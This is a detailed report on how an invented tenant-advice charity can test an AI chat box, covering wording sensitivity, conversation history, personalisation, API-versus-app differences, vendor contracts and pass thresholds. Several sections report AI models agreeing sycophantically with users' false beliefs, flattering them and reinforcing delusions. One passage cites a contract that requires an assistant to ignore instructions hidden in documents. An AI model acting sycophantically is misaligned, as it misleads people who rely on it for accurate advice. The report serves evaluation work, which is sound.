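These percentages somewhat overstate how often a right answer became wrong. On the two factual benchmarks, graders could also mark an answer "not attempted", so a change from a wrong answer to a refusal counts too. People who checked about 1,250 of the rewordings judged that 92–98% had exactly the same meaning as the original questions. Some variation between identical runs also remains. But these effects are too small to explain mixed results on 30% of questions.

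Larger models were more stable, as were models that reasoned at length before answering, but neither kind was fully stable. The newest models in the test, GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, date from 2025. Stronger models will probably show fewer changes on the same questions, but it is less clear that they will on questions that are difficult for them.

Accuracy should not be the only measure, because it can rise even when a user such as an advice charity would consider the outputs seriously worse. In the same experiment, Faghih and colleagues had models paraphrase a question several times before answering it, and accuracy on SimpleQA rose for six of seven models. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3, correct answers rose from 2.7% to 4.0%, but wrong answers rose from 48.3% to 76.3% because the model declined to answer far less often.

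Users may not be able to rely on one good phrasing of their instructions. Sadrieh (2026) studied four models from two families in a master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, and found that, on average, 54% of the variability on single examples came from the interaction between the phrasing and the particular example. A phrasing that helped on one question hurt on another, and phrasings were rarely the best or worst throughout.

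### What newer models do

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported effects as large as the early ones. They tested prompts with worked examples before the real question, and changed only the character separating the examples. Across 30 characters, accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU varied by 18 to 29 points for three small open models. One of these was the Gemma-2 model whose scores seemed steady when Hua and colleagues used a judge model to grade its answers. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" as the separator and 33.0% with "?".

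GPT-4o's gap of 46 points is atypical. The model averaged 69.3% over all 30 separators, with a standard deviation of 8.8, so its score with "?" was more than four standard deviations below average. Most separators did far less harm. The result applies to users who include sample questions and answers in their instructions, which is common practice. A simple remedy is to tell the model which separator to expect, which raised one model's score by 14 points.

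The best recent evidence that wording matters even with reliable scoring comes from Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*. They gave 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, 100 short tasks with a required number of words, and varied only the phrasing of that requirement. A program counted the words in each reply, so no judge model or choice of reference answer could affect the score. The main results exclude two older Gemini models that hardly ever complied.

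| Instruction (*N* is the required number of words) | Replies with exactly *N* words |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly *N* words | 49.5% |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly *N* words | 50.1% |
| Do not use more or fewer than *N* words | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than *N* | 28.9% |
| Use no word count except *N* | 18.7% |

The last figure comes from a second run, in which the plain instruction scored 49.2%. Rankings also changed, with Claude Opus 4.8 coming first with the plain instruction and fifth with "Use no word count except *N*".

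Further tests cast doubt on the apparent explanation that negative wording lowers compliance. In a group of nine models, a positively worded instruction with the number near its end had 36.7% compliance, against 54.9% for the plain version. When Zhan and colleagues asked for a strict data format instead of a word count, the "avoid" wording did best. The effect was smaller when any length from 8 to 12 words was acceptable, with compliance of 89.4% for the plain wording and 80.6% for "avoid".

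Models from 2026 are therefore still sensitive to wording on at least some tasks. But counting words exactly is a narrow and awkward task for a language model, and GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning turned off. The charity should not expect 30-point swings in legal advice, but its own instructions, such as "never give a deadline without naming its source", may work much better in one phrasing than in another with the same meaning.

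Other recent results were much more stable. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, 1,037 questions from the American law school entrance test. One prompt asked for the answer, another assigned the role of an expert and prescribed a method, and a third demanded a single letter. Across these prompts, GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%.

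If a model answers almost every question correctly with each of two prompts, few of its answers can have changed between right and wrong. For example, if it gets 1.2% of questions wrong with one prompt and 1.4% with the other, at most 2.6% can have changed. But these questions were easy for the models and offered five answer options, so the result doesn't carry over to open questions that a model often gets wrong. Turning off the reasoning of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 affected accuracy more than changing the prompt did, lowering it by up to 8 points.

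Ku's data also show that a small test can suggest an effect that isn't there. On a separate test of 77 questions, not many more than the charity's 60, a small model scored 53%, 60% and 70% with the three prompts, which looks like strong sensitivity. On the 1,037 questions, it scored between 62% and 63% with all three.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) likewise found no statistically reliable change in how often four models put the same party first when it reworded 262 dilemmas. This result is also an average, so changes on individual dilemmas could have cancelled out.

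Repeating a prompt will not reveal whether the output depends on its wording. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models picked the most important genes from laboratory results. Two nearly identical prompts each produced very stable lists over repeated runs, but the lists differed from each other. The prompts had slightly different emphases, so some of the difference may have been appropriate. Even so, a tester who repeated only one of them would have concluded that the model's choice of genes was settled.

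In medical answers, it matters which part of the output changed. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) gives the example of an older smoker with a productive cough. When the researcher replaced some words with synonyms, the model still diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease but no longer followed the required output format. When the researcher reordered the sentences, the model changed its diagnosis to fluid in the lungs. A strict program would mark both replies wrong, but only the changed diagnosis endangers the patient. The study tested older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, so its results are weak evidence about current ones.

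### Conversation history and documents

Most benchmarks put all the facts in one message, but tenants often spread them over several. Someone may write "I got an eviction notice, what do I do", mention the date two messages later, and only then say that the landlord lives in the same building.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reproduced this pattern with existing benchmark tasks. It split each complete instruction into pieces, which a simulated user revealed over a conversation. The first piece gave the general aim, and each later one added a detail. The models received the same information in total but performed worse, so the loss came from how the information arrived. This is probably because the model's early replies, based on half the facts, stay in the context and influence what follows. Vendors have released several generations of models since then, so the size of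 the effect in 2025 is a poor guide to its size now. The method is still useful because the charity can split its own questions in the same way.

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) uses two AI agents, one playing the patient and the other the doctor, to turn a written case into a conversation with the same medical information. Researchers can then compare what models and people recommend after reading each version.

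Earlier conversation can change a model's answer even when it is unrelated to the question. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, placed random conversations from a public collection of chatbot logs before 514 MMLU questions. They compared the answers with ten runs of each question without any history. For 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini's answers with a history included at least one that never appeared in the runs without history. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the share was 25%.

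Some of these new answers must be due to chance. If a model gives a certain wrong answer to a question 10% of the time, whatever came before, that answer has a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) of being missing from ten runs and a 65% chance of appearing at least once in another ten. Both would happen for about 23% of such questions even if history had no effect. Gemini's overall MMLU scores are better evidence of an effect. Its scores with random histories were all below its lowest score without them, although the difference was only a few points.

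Distracting text in a document can also lower a model's performance. In a study by Bolton and colleagues, summarised by Alkaeed, adding distracting sentences to clinical questions lowered performance by 20% for a small Llama 2 model and by 38% for a Mistral model. Performance fell less for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. More text can sometimes make a model more stable, however. Su and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which models given hundreds of worked examples became much less sensitive to the order of the examples.

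Neither result gives an error rate for a current model that has to find one clause in a 40-page tenancy agreement. That rate depends on the document, the software that selects passages from it, and how much of it reaches the model. The charity can check whether its leaflet search adds a page about a different kind of tenancy, which would act as a distraction. It can also check how the software joins leaflets together, since the separator results suggest this may affect outputs, though Su and colleagues tested worked examples, not retrieved documents.

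### The person who seems to be asking

The way people write reveals things about them, many of which have no bearing on the right answer. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such details change models' answers about medical cases, some of them real patients' posts from an online forum. They swapped the patient's gender or removed signs of it, after excluding cases where gender was relevant. They also rewrote some messages in a more colourful or more uncertain tone. Five models then decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed to see someone in person, or needed a test or referral. Ten physicians judged a large share of the same cases, and none saw two versions of one case.

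On the original messages, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of physicians 91.7% of the time, slightly more than individual physicians did (90.5%). When the messages were rewritten in a colourful tone, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 points and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 16. For several models, changing the tone reduced accuracy more than changing the gender did. Most of the models also recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and the rewritten messages often made this worse.

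A change of tone might carry medical information, since a patient who sounds frightened may be in more pain. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on cases where the majority of physicians gave the same advice for both versions. The average changes in accuracy over all four kinds of rewriting were:

| Who gave the advice | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
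| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

The physicians' figure is close to zero partly because the researchers kept only cases in which the physicians' majority advice did not change. The models' figures are more informative. Two models often changed their advice where doctors saw no reason to, and the steadiest was MedGemma, a medical model that did poorly on the original messages. The most accurate model on the original messages is therefore not necessarily the most stable. All five models are old by the standards of late 2026, so their ranking has little value now, but using experts to decide whether a difference should matter is still a good design.

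Wang and colleagues also tested how stored memory and other personalisation affect replies. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, who logged in to their accounts, pasted in 13 prompts and copied back the replies. The researchers compared these with replies to requests sent directly to the models with no history.

When the prompt asked for companies to consider, blank requests produced recommendations for Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%, compared with 35% and 37% in real accounts. Real accounts also produced more varied suggestions than blank requests on each of nine questions about topics such as films, restaurants and haircuts. Answers to factual questions varied more too. On one medical question from MMLU, real accounts produced all four possible answers, including some that never appeared in response to blank requests.

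The contrast is large, but the study used only four benchmark questions, deliberately chosen because the models already answered them inconsistently. The results therefore do not estimate how often personalisation changes a factual answer. A logged-in chat product also has its own system instructions and settings, which could account for part of the difference. Comparing old accounts with new, empty ones in the same product would separate the effect of memory from that of the instructions and settings.

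Wang and colleagues also roughly estimated the effect on a larger set of questions by simulating users. Besides the random histories, they gave the models short descriptions of ten invented people and ran the 514 MMLU questions for each person. The scores differed between these people by amounts comparable to the 3.7 points that separated the first- and fifth-ranked models on a public leaderboard. Both models in the study are from 2024 or early 2025, and later models may use personal information better or worse.

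How much of this applies to the charity depends on its product. If every chat starts without stored memory, the charity can ignore the effect of old sessions, but not the effect of what tenants say about themselves in the current one. Old sessions may affect the answers a housing adviser gets from a personal ChatGPT account at work, so a colleague who tests the same question in another account may get a different answer.

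### Agreement with the asker

A tenant may write, "My landlord says two weeks' notice is legal, so I have to go, don't I?" Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with such statements sycophancy. It is especially dangerous in an advice service because people often already believe something false when they ask.

*AfriSyCo* (2026) measured how strongly a confident assertion draws models towards the asserted answer, using 100 questions with African-language content. The effect averaged 30.4 percentage points across three phrasings of the assertion, from 20.1 points with the weakest to 42.5 with the strongest. In a small test in Twi, a language spoken in Ghana, rewording 48 prompts cut the rate at which an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model chose the endorsed answer from 70.8% to 4.2%. A tester who tried only one of these wordings could have concluded that the model was highly sycophantic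 or barely sycophantic, depending on the wording.

*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text. It took questions that each model had answered correctly and applied five kinds of pressure, each in four wordings, which produced 7,134 graded answers. Results varied more between models (estimated variance 1.43) than between wordings of the same kind of pressure (0.45). AfriSyCo also found large differences between models.

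A rate of agreement measured on one model is therefore almost useless for predicting another's, and neither study gives a figure for the strongest models of late 2026. The rate can also change when a product is updated. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. The charity needs to test its own system, phrasing the tenant's mistaken belief in several ways.

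### Changes the user wants

A useful system should change its output when the relevant facts change. A tenant with a long fixed-term agreement may have rights that a lodger in the landlord's home does not, and a notice that was valid last year may be invalid under this year's law. If the charity changes one of these facts in a question and the advice stays the same, the system has probably made a mistake.

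Spelling, politeness, the tenant's name and the presence of an irrelevant leaflet should not change the legal advice, though the rest of the reply can change. Someone who writes in short, simple sentences may be better served by a short, simple answer, and someone who sounds desperate may need the number of an emergency helpline first. Both should get the same advice on whether the notice is valid and how long they have. A tester who compares whole replies would count these helpful adjustments as failures.

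Variety can be good or bad, depending on the task. Real accounts received a wider range of company suggestions than blank requests did, and a job seeker might welcome suggestions that reflect earlier conversations. The same variety in answers to a medical exam question means that some people received a wrong answer.

It is harder to tell whether some details should change the output. A remark about immigration status may be legally irrelevant to an eviction notice in one place and important in another. A tenant's statement that the notice is valid proves nothing if the tenant is repeating the landlord's opinion, but it matters if a court has already ruled. If the tenant says "I think it came in March," the AI should ask about the date, even if the tenant's nervousness should not affect its advice.

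Housing advisers have to make these distinctions. They can use the method of Gourabathina and colleagues and give two versions of a question to different advisers without telling them what has changed. If the advisers' answers agree, that is some evidence that the system should give the same advice to both versions, but not proof. Gourabathina and colleagues caution that two messages can lead to the same yes-or-no recommendation without being equivalent.

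The charity also needs some pairs of questions with different correct answers, because a chat box that told every tenant to consult a solicitor would pass any test that changed only names, spelling or tone.

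## Getting access to the system that will actually be used

The charity's staff can put a question to the vendor's model in at least three places. They can type it into the vendor's consumer chat app. They can send it by program through the API (application programming interface), which lets one piece of software send requests to another. Or they can set up a private copy of the chat box that tenants will use and ask it there. The app is the easiest to try and the API is the fastest, but only the private copy includes the charity's instructions, leaflet search and filters.

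Testing a different system from the one that will be used can make the results look better or worse than they should. A bare API call leaves out whatever the finished product adds. If an adviser tries ten questions in a consumer app, features that the charity's chat box won't have can improve or worsen the answers.

### What a chat product adds

Some of these additions are hidden instructions. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's Claude apps start every conversation with instructions that it updates from time to time, and the updates do not apply to the API. For its current models, Anthropic publishes only one version, which covers some chats with web search turned off.

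A product can also use different models for different messages. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a router in ChatGPT that sends sensitive parts of a conversation, such as signs of acute distress, to different models. The head of ChatGPT, quoted in Willison (2025), said the switch is temporary and happens message by message. If the charity's vendor did the same, a tenant who wrote that she could not cope might get her answer about the deadline from a different model than a calm tenant would. OpenAI also gives a more restricted version of ChatGPT to people it identifies as under 18 and people whose age it can't determine, so a tester whose account is treated as an adult's would not see that version.

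Even careful testers may not get the system they select, because the product has its own rules for switching. *Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, on 50 questions that patients had posted online. The testers selected ChatGPT Health for every question, but it came on for only 42. The other eight were all about the health of someone other than the person asking.

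### How far the API and the app differ

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, compared the two routes for seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families. Between March and May 2026 they sent identical questions from nine benchmarks to each app and to the closest matching model on the API. They opened a new chat for every question, turned off memory and chat history, sent the matching requests within seconds of each other, and ran everything five times. Scores were on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, but the gap varied a great deal:

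| System and benchmark | Score through the API | Score in the app |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, sycophancy | 72.6% | 44.2% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking, WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT 5.3 Instant, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 89.0% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, TruthfulQA | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| GPT 5.3 Instant, BBQ (social bias) | 91.5% | 93.9% |

The sycophancy benchmark takes posts by people who ask whether they behaved badly and pairs each with a version that reverses who was in the wrong. A model fails a pair if it sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed about 27% of the pairs through the API and 56% in the app, so an API test would have badly understated how readily the app agrees with people. This benchmark accounts for a good part of the overall gap, which averages about 2.4 points over the other eight benchmarks.

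A buyer who compares two systems through the API but will use the app could pick the wrong one. On BBQ, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the app (90.8% to 93.9%).

The researchers then tried to make the API behave like the apps by adding publicly circulated versions of the apps' hidden instructions. Repeated runs became about as inconsistent as in the apps, but the average size of the accuracy gap only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. (These figures are larger than 3.4 because they measure the gap regardless of which side scored higher, and they cover only five systems.) Changing the sampling settings made no significant difference to accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning mattered in only one of eight trials. Those trials covered just two benchmarks, neither among those with the largest gaps, so settings may still explain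 part of the largest gaps. The apps and the API may also have been running different versions of the models, since vendors don't generally disclose which version an app uses.

Users can't reliably test through the API and subtract a fixed amount, because the gap between the API and the app isn't stable. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 20-turn conversations in which a model played someone with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. ChatGPT-4o's harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, was nearly twice as intense through the API as in the app. For ChatGPT-5 the difference was smaller and went the other way. OpenAI had offered both API models as stand-ins for the app. The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain, because there were only 14 conversations per condition and the human graders agreed only moderately. *Is your LLM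 an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) compared seven models and found that their answers to psychological questionnaires were less hostile through the API than in the apps, although one might expect the apps to have stricter safeguards.

Pu and colleagues found a similar reversal in how often replies requested more information from the patient. Such requests matter a lot in advice work because, for example, a chatbot can't give a tenant the right deadline without knowing when the notice arrived. With GPT-5.3, 76% of replies in ChatGPT and 54% through the API requested more information. With GPT-5.4, the figures were 52% and 77%.

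The medical content of the replies differed much less. The researchers listed the clinical concepts in each GPT-5.3 reply and measured how far the lists overlapped, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average overlap was 0.615 between ChatGPT and API replies, and 0.653 between repeated replies from the same source, so most of the variation in content was ordinary variation between runs. An API test can be a fair guide to what an app's answers contain, at least for single questions in a fresh chat, but users have to check this for their own systems.

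### What to record for every run

The charity needs a record of the conditions behind each of its 2,700 outputs. If the chat box gives a tenant the wrong deadline and nobody can reproduce the failure, the charity will struggle to fix it or convince the vendor that it happened.

| Record | What the charity writes down |
|---|---|
| Endpoint and route | The address its software called, and whether the question went through the chat box or straight to the API |
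| Version identifier | The model name it requested and the name that came back, or "unknown" |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning level, length limit, and whether web search and other tools were on; "default" where it left a setting alone |
| Full input | Everything its software sent, in order: instructions, earlier messages, leaflet passages and the question |
| Account state | Which account and subscription, what memory and personalisation were on, and whether the session was new |
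| Time | Date, time and time zone |
| Full output | The whole reply with its links, plus any error, refusal or second attempt |

The charity should request a dated release of the model where one exists, such as "gpt-5.4-2026-03-05", which Wang, Baumann and colleagues used. They also used "gpt-5.3-chat-latest", an alias that the vendor can point to a newer model. Even with a dated release, the filters and serving software around the model can change, so the charity should also record the time of each run.

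The full input can reveal the cause of a wrong answer. For example, the leaflet search might add a page about lodgers to a question from a tenant with a fixed-term agreement, and the charity will see this only if its software saved that page. Users of a consumer app can't see the full input, so they should record what they typed and mark the rest as unknown.

Testers can also miss part of the output when they copy it. In ChatGPT, GPT-5.4 displayed a short preamble before each answer, but the app's copy button left it out. Pu and colleagues noticed this and selected the whole text by hand. Someone who relied on the button would have graded less text than patients saw.

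The charity sets up its private copy with the same instructions, leaflets, filters and model version as the public chat box, and a program sends the test questions and fills in the record. All the tenants in the questions are invented, so the records contain nobody's personal details. Staff then type a few dozen of the questions into the public web page, some of them on a phone, and compare the replies with the stored ones. The program would probably miss faults in the page itself, such as cutting off long messages or dropping the tenant's first question from a long chat.

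### When outsiders test a consumer product

The charity controls its own web page, but people who test somebody else's chat product have much less control over it. *Testing the Black Box* (Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a test can get stuck.

One group of researchers wanted to know whether consumer chatbots give different health advice to different kinds of patient, and whether the chatbots are sycophantic. They invented patients who differed in location, browsing context, beliefs and social circumstances, then turned established questionnaires, such as one on attitudes to vaccination, into multi-turn conversations. In principle, a tester could give two patients the same symptoms but different beliefs, and attribute any difference in advice to the beliefs.

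That inference requires everything else to stay the same, and the researchers could not ensure that it did. The products did not show whether replies depended on location, cookies, account history, memory, the device or the subscription, and the researchers could not always return a session to a known clean state. If two invented patients with separate accounts got different advice, the cause might be their stated beliefs, something about the accounts, a safety filter or chance. Repeating each conversation would let the researchers estimate how much the advice varied by chance, but would not separate the other causes.

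Wang, Baumann and colleagues rotated their runs across several accounts and found no significant difference between them, which is somewhat reassuring. But their accounts were all new, on the same network and on matching subscriptions, with personalisation turned off, whereas real patients' accounts vary in all these respects.

Testing at scale was the other obstacle. Differences that depend on a patient's background may be small or rare, so finding them takes many conversations. The products' terms of service restricted automated testing in the browser, rate limits capped the number of messages, and bot detection, including CAPTCHAs, could block a script. Breaking terms of service is generally a matter of civil contract law, but a company can respond by closing accounts, blocking IP addresses, sending legal threats or suing. The API avoids most of these problems, but it may lack the personalisation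 the researchers wanted to study.

*Testing the Black Box* reports obstacles but doesn't give measured error rates, name the products tested or state the number of conversations. It says that factual questions got stable answers while sycophancy emerged over longer conversations, but without those details this is a lead for other testers to follow up rather than a measurement to cite. Its conclusion that no reliable framework for independent evaluation exists is also a little overstated, since Wang, Baumann and colleagues managed a large browser test by limiting themselves to 150 questions every three hours. At that pace, collecting the charity's 2,700 outputs would take 54 hours, which is slow but feasible. They too caution that terms of service may restrict browser automation.

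Gorijavolu and colleagues propose four reforms:

- Developers should disclose which kinds of information about a person can influence health-related replies, without having to reveal their algorithms.
- Consumer products should show stable version identifiers and have meaningful public logs of changes.
- Companies should give independent researchers permission to test at scale under conditions like those in the browser, with a "safe harbour", a promise not to penalise those who follow agreed rules on privacy, rate limits and disclosure.
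- Developers should monitor health-related replies after launch and report on safety periodically, much as regulators can require of medical device makers.

Pu and colleagues go further and want regulators to require an API that reproduces what consumers get. Testers could then test at scale and vary one feature at a time. But they would depend on the vendor to keep the API faithful to the consumer app, and OpenAI's stand-ins for ChatGPT show that outsiders would still need to compare the two now and then.

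Vendors have legitimate reasons to limit automated traffic, since test scripts could also be used to overload a service or copy it. A safe harbour for automated testing within rate limits addresses that concern better than a general right to automate would. A paying customer can ask for the same permission in its contract.

### What contracts allow

Standard terms differ widely on testing. PointClickCare's *Addendum to MSA* (2026), a contract for an AI scribe that runs on technology from the company Nabla, forbids customers from disclosing to any third party "the results of any benchmarking or performance testing". Customers may still test the scribe themselves, but a clinic that found it confusing two drugs would apparently breach the contract by sending its test results to another clinic. The addendum also bars customers from giving third parties access to the service, which makes it hard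 to hire an outside tester without permission.

The terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, expressly allow customers to run benchmarks. A customer that does so must give AWS all the information needed to replicate the test and include it in any disclosure. AWS may in return benchmark the customer's products. These terms are much better for public knowledge, since others can check disclosed results, but they are a drawback for a user that wants to keep some test questions private. Read literally, they require the customer to give AWS the details even if it publishes nothing.

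Other clauses restrict how a user can test. OpenAI's *Education Terms* prohibit automatically extracting data or output, which appears to rule out using a script to type questions into the chat page and save the replies. A 2025 copy of OpenAI's business agreement bars customers from bypassing rate limits and from transferring API keys (the passwords that programs use) to third parties, so a charity on those terms could not simply give its key to a testing firm.

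Vendors' promises of notice often don't cover changes in a model's outputs. A copy of AWS's customer agreement on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to terms, promises at least 12 months' notice before AWS discontinues a material functionality, but this doesn't cover a model that stays available and answers differently. PointClickCare promises 60 days' notice of changes to the contract, but not of changes to the model. The health-software company Upvio warns in its *Terms & Conditions* that the performance and outputs of its AI services may change over time. More helpfully, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list changes to its API by date, with exact identifiers for new models. But a vendor can stop publishing such a log unless the contract requires it.

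PointClickCare keeps no audit logs of customers' use of the scribe and permanently deletes transcripts when the retention period ends. A clinic that wants to investigate an error after that must have already exported the transcript.

The charity would do well to ask its vendor for these terms in writing:

- It may test by automated means, at an agreed rate, and may hire others to do so.
- It may publish the results and share them with other charities and with regulators, after giving the vendor a short period to respond.
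- The vendor will give notice before it changes the model, the filters or any instructions of its own, and will keep the old version available for a stated time.
- The charity gets a test environment that matches the live service in all those respects.
- Each reply carries a version identifier and a request number, and the vendor keeps matching logs for long enough to investigate a complaint.

The vendor may well refuse to negotiate with such a small customer. The charity can then compare several vendors' standard terms before choosing one, and keep its own records where the vendor won't. A ban on publishing matters less to a charity that only wants to decide whether to launch than to a group of charities hoping to share the work. A ban on automated testing would be more serious, because typing 2,700 questions by hand is impractical.

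### Who has a duty to test

For some users, the clearest duty to check outputs comes from their contract. PointClickCare's customers agree to be solely responsible for finding and correcting errors before they rely on a note, and they indemnify the company against claims for deaths or injuries caused by failing to do so. Reading each note is different from testing the AI scribe beforehand, but a clinic that accepts this risk has good reason to find out how often the notes are wrong and which mistakes its staff are likely to miss.

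US bank regulators have long advised banks to validate the models they buy. On 17 April 2026 they replaced their 2011 guidance with a shorter version, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* says sound practice includes understanding how a vendor's model works, what data went into developing it and how well it performs. A bank should also keep comparing the model's outputs with actual outcomes, even if the vendor withholds its code and data. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes this as a lighter touch than the 2011 guidance, which also called for contingency plans in case a vendor's service was disrupted.

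SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, which is described in a footnote as novel and rapidly evolving. It is also unenforceable and mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A large bank therefore has official advice on validating a vendor's credit model, but the only instruction for a vendor's chatbot is to let the bank's general risk management determine the controls. This gap is awkward because a chatbot's answers are harder to check than a credit score. The principles would transfer quite well, though a bank would need another way to judge answers that have no later outcome to compare them with. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (2026), one of the three agencies behind the guidance, announced that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

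The EU AI Act places duties on users, or deployers, but the main ones apply only to high-risk systems and have not yet taken effect. Amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026 extended the deadlines, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. They will apply to other high-risk systems from 2028.

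Article 26 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. These duties concern monitoring more than testing before launch, but a deployer that has never tested its system will struggle to tell from monitoring whether the system has got worse. If the charity operates in the EU, it needs legal advice on whether a chat box about eviction notices counts as high-risk.

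## Stating what the output must do in each context

The charity wants its chat box to give tenants "accurate advice", but no reply could clearly break that requirement. It doesn't specify which errors count, how many are too many, or whether a correct explanation that omits the deadline is accurate. Before it sees any results, the charity needs rules that a reply can fail.

### From an aim to a pass rule

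A wrong reply does harm when somebody acts on it, so the charity's advisers begin by listing the decisions tenants make after reading a reply. They write down what a tenant could lose from each decision, rank these losses by how serious and how hard to reverse they are, and write a pass rule for each. The entries below, ordered from worst harm to mildest, are invented, and so is the charity.

| Tenant's decision | Harm from a wrong reply | A reply passes if | Pass rate required in every context |
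|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to leave by the date on the notice | Gives up a home they could have kept | It gives the right earliest leaving date, or asks for a fact the tenant left out that decides it | 100% |
| When to answer court papers | Loses the case without a hearing | It gives the right last day to answer, or asks when the papers came if the tenant hasn't said | 100% |
| Whether to keep paying rent | Runs up debts that help the landlord's case | It tells the tenant to keep paying until an adviser has looked at the case | 98% |
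| Whether to call an adviser | Waits too long for help | It gives the charity's number when a deadline is less than a week away | 90% |

Each rule specifies what the reply must contain, so a chat box can't meet them all by sending everyone to an adviser. A reply also fails if it gives a leaving date when the tenant hasn't said when the notice arrived, because even a correct date would be a guess.

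Developers' documents can supply more requirements, though customers cannot check many of the claims in them. One such document is the system card, in which a developer describes how a model behaves and how the developer tested it. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) found 56 safety claims in the system cards of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Outsiders could test only 29 of them by sending prompts. A well-known safety benchmark covered the same broad subjects but had a relevant prompt for only 17 of those 29. The charity should therefore check that every requirement has at least one test case of its own.

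### Fixing thresholds in advance

Writing the threshold down before testing keeps the charity from choosing one to fit the results, or at least makes it visible if someone does. Without a written threshold, the charity could see that 94% of replies about rent had passed and easily decide that 94% was good enough.

Percentages are hard to judge, so the advisers convert them into numbers of tenants. If 1,000 tenants a year ask about rent, a pass rate of 98% means 20 bad replies. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how good the replies would be without the chat box. The charity can have its own advisers answer some of the test questions, mark their answers by the same rules, and use the result as a baseline. Requiring 98% from the chat box would be odd if advisers manage 92%, unless tenants are less likely to question its replies than an adviser's.

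The thresholds apply within each context because a high overall pass rate can hide a low pass rate in one context. If eight of the nine contexts had a pass rate of 100% and the ninth had 73%, the average would still be 97%.

If the requirement is 100%, one confirmed failure blocks the launch, at least for that kind of question. Liang likewise suggests zero critical safety failures as a typical condition for release, though a test with no failures can't rule out rare ones.

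### Acceptance contracts

Liang's proposal of June 2026 offers a format for these requirements, an "acceptance contract" that states what the system must do, what it must not do, how the team will measure this, and who is accountable for the remaining risk. In Liang's worked example, a company wants an assistant that answers employees' questions about its policies. The functional contract requires answers based on the policy documents, and a clarifying question when the employee has left something out. The factual contract requires a traceable citation for every statement about eligibility. The safety contract says the assistant must refuse to reveal other employees' protected information and must ignore instructions hidden in documents. The business contract requires fewer cases passed to the help desk, with no increase in complaints or reopened cases, and the operational contract limits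 response time and cost.

The company releases a new version only if it passes every critical contract. It doesn't release a version that sends fewer cases to the help desk but makes more unsupported citations. In a single combined score, the improvement could have offset the extra unsupported citations.

The team first writes tests that the current system fails, then improves the system, then releases it once it passes. Liang calls this "red-train-green", but the "train" step includes changes that don't touch the model. The charity can rewrite its instructions, correct its leaflets or narrow the range of questions the chat box answers. Its contract for leaving dates might look like this:

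| Item | The charity's entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The reply gives the right earliest leaving date, or asks for the missing fact |
| Must not affect the date | Spelling, tone, the tenant's name |
| Must affect the date | Type of tenancy, day the notice arrived |
| Threshold | No failures in any context |
| If it fails | The chat box passes questions about dates to an adviser |
| Owner | Head of advice |
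| Review | When the law changes, and at least once a year |

Liang wants teams to justify any later change to a threshold, since changing a threshold can matter as much as changing the model. If the charity launches despite a failure, it should record who approved the exception and why.

Putting a badly chosen requirement in this format doesn't make it a good one, as Liang acknowledges. If the charity copied the business contract and demanded fewer calls to advisers, it would reward a chat box that discouraged desperate tenants from calling. Writing contracts also takes advisers' time, so a small charity could reasonably write full contracts for the two critical harms and one line for each of the others.

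### Requirements that compare two outputs

The entries on what must and must not affect the date can be written as equations. Let $f(q,c)$ be the output for question $q$ in context $c$, and let $g$ be a function that extracts the part of the output that matters, such as the leaving date. An invariance requirement says that changing the context from $c$ to $c'$ must leave that part alone:

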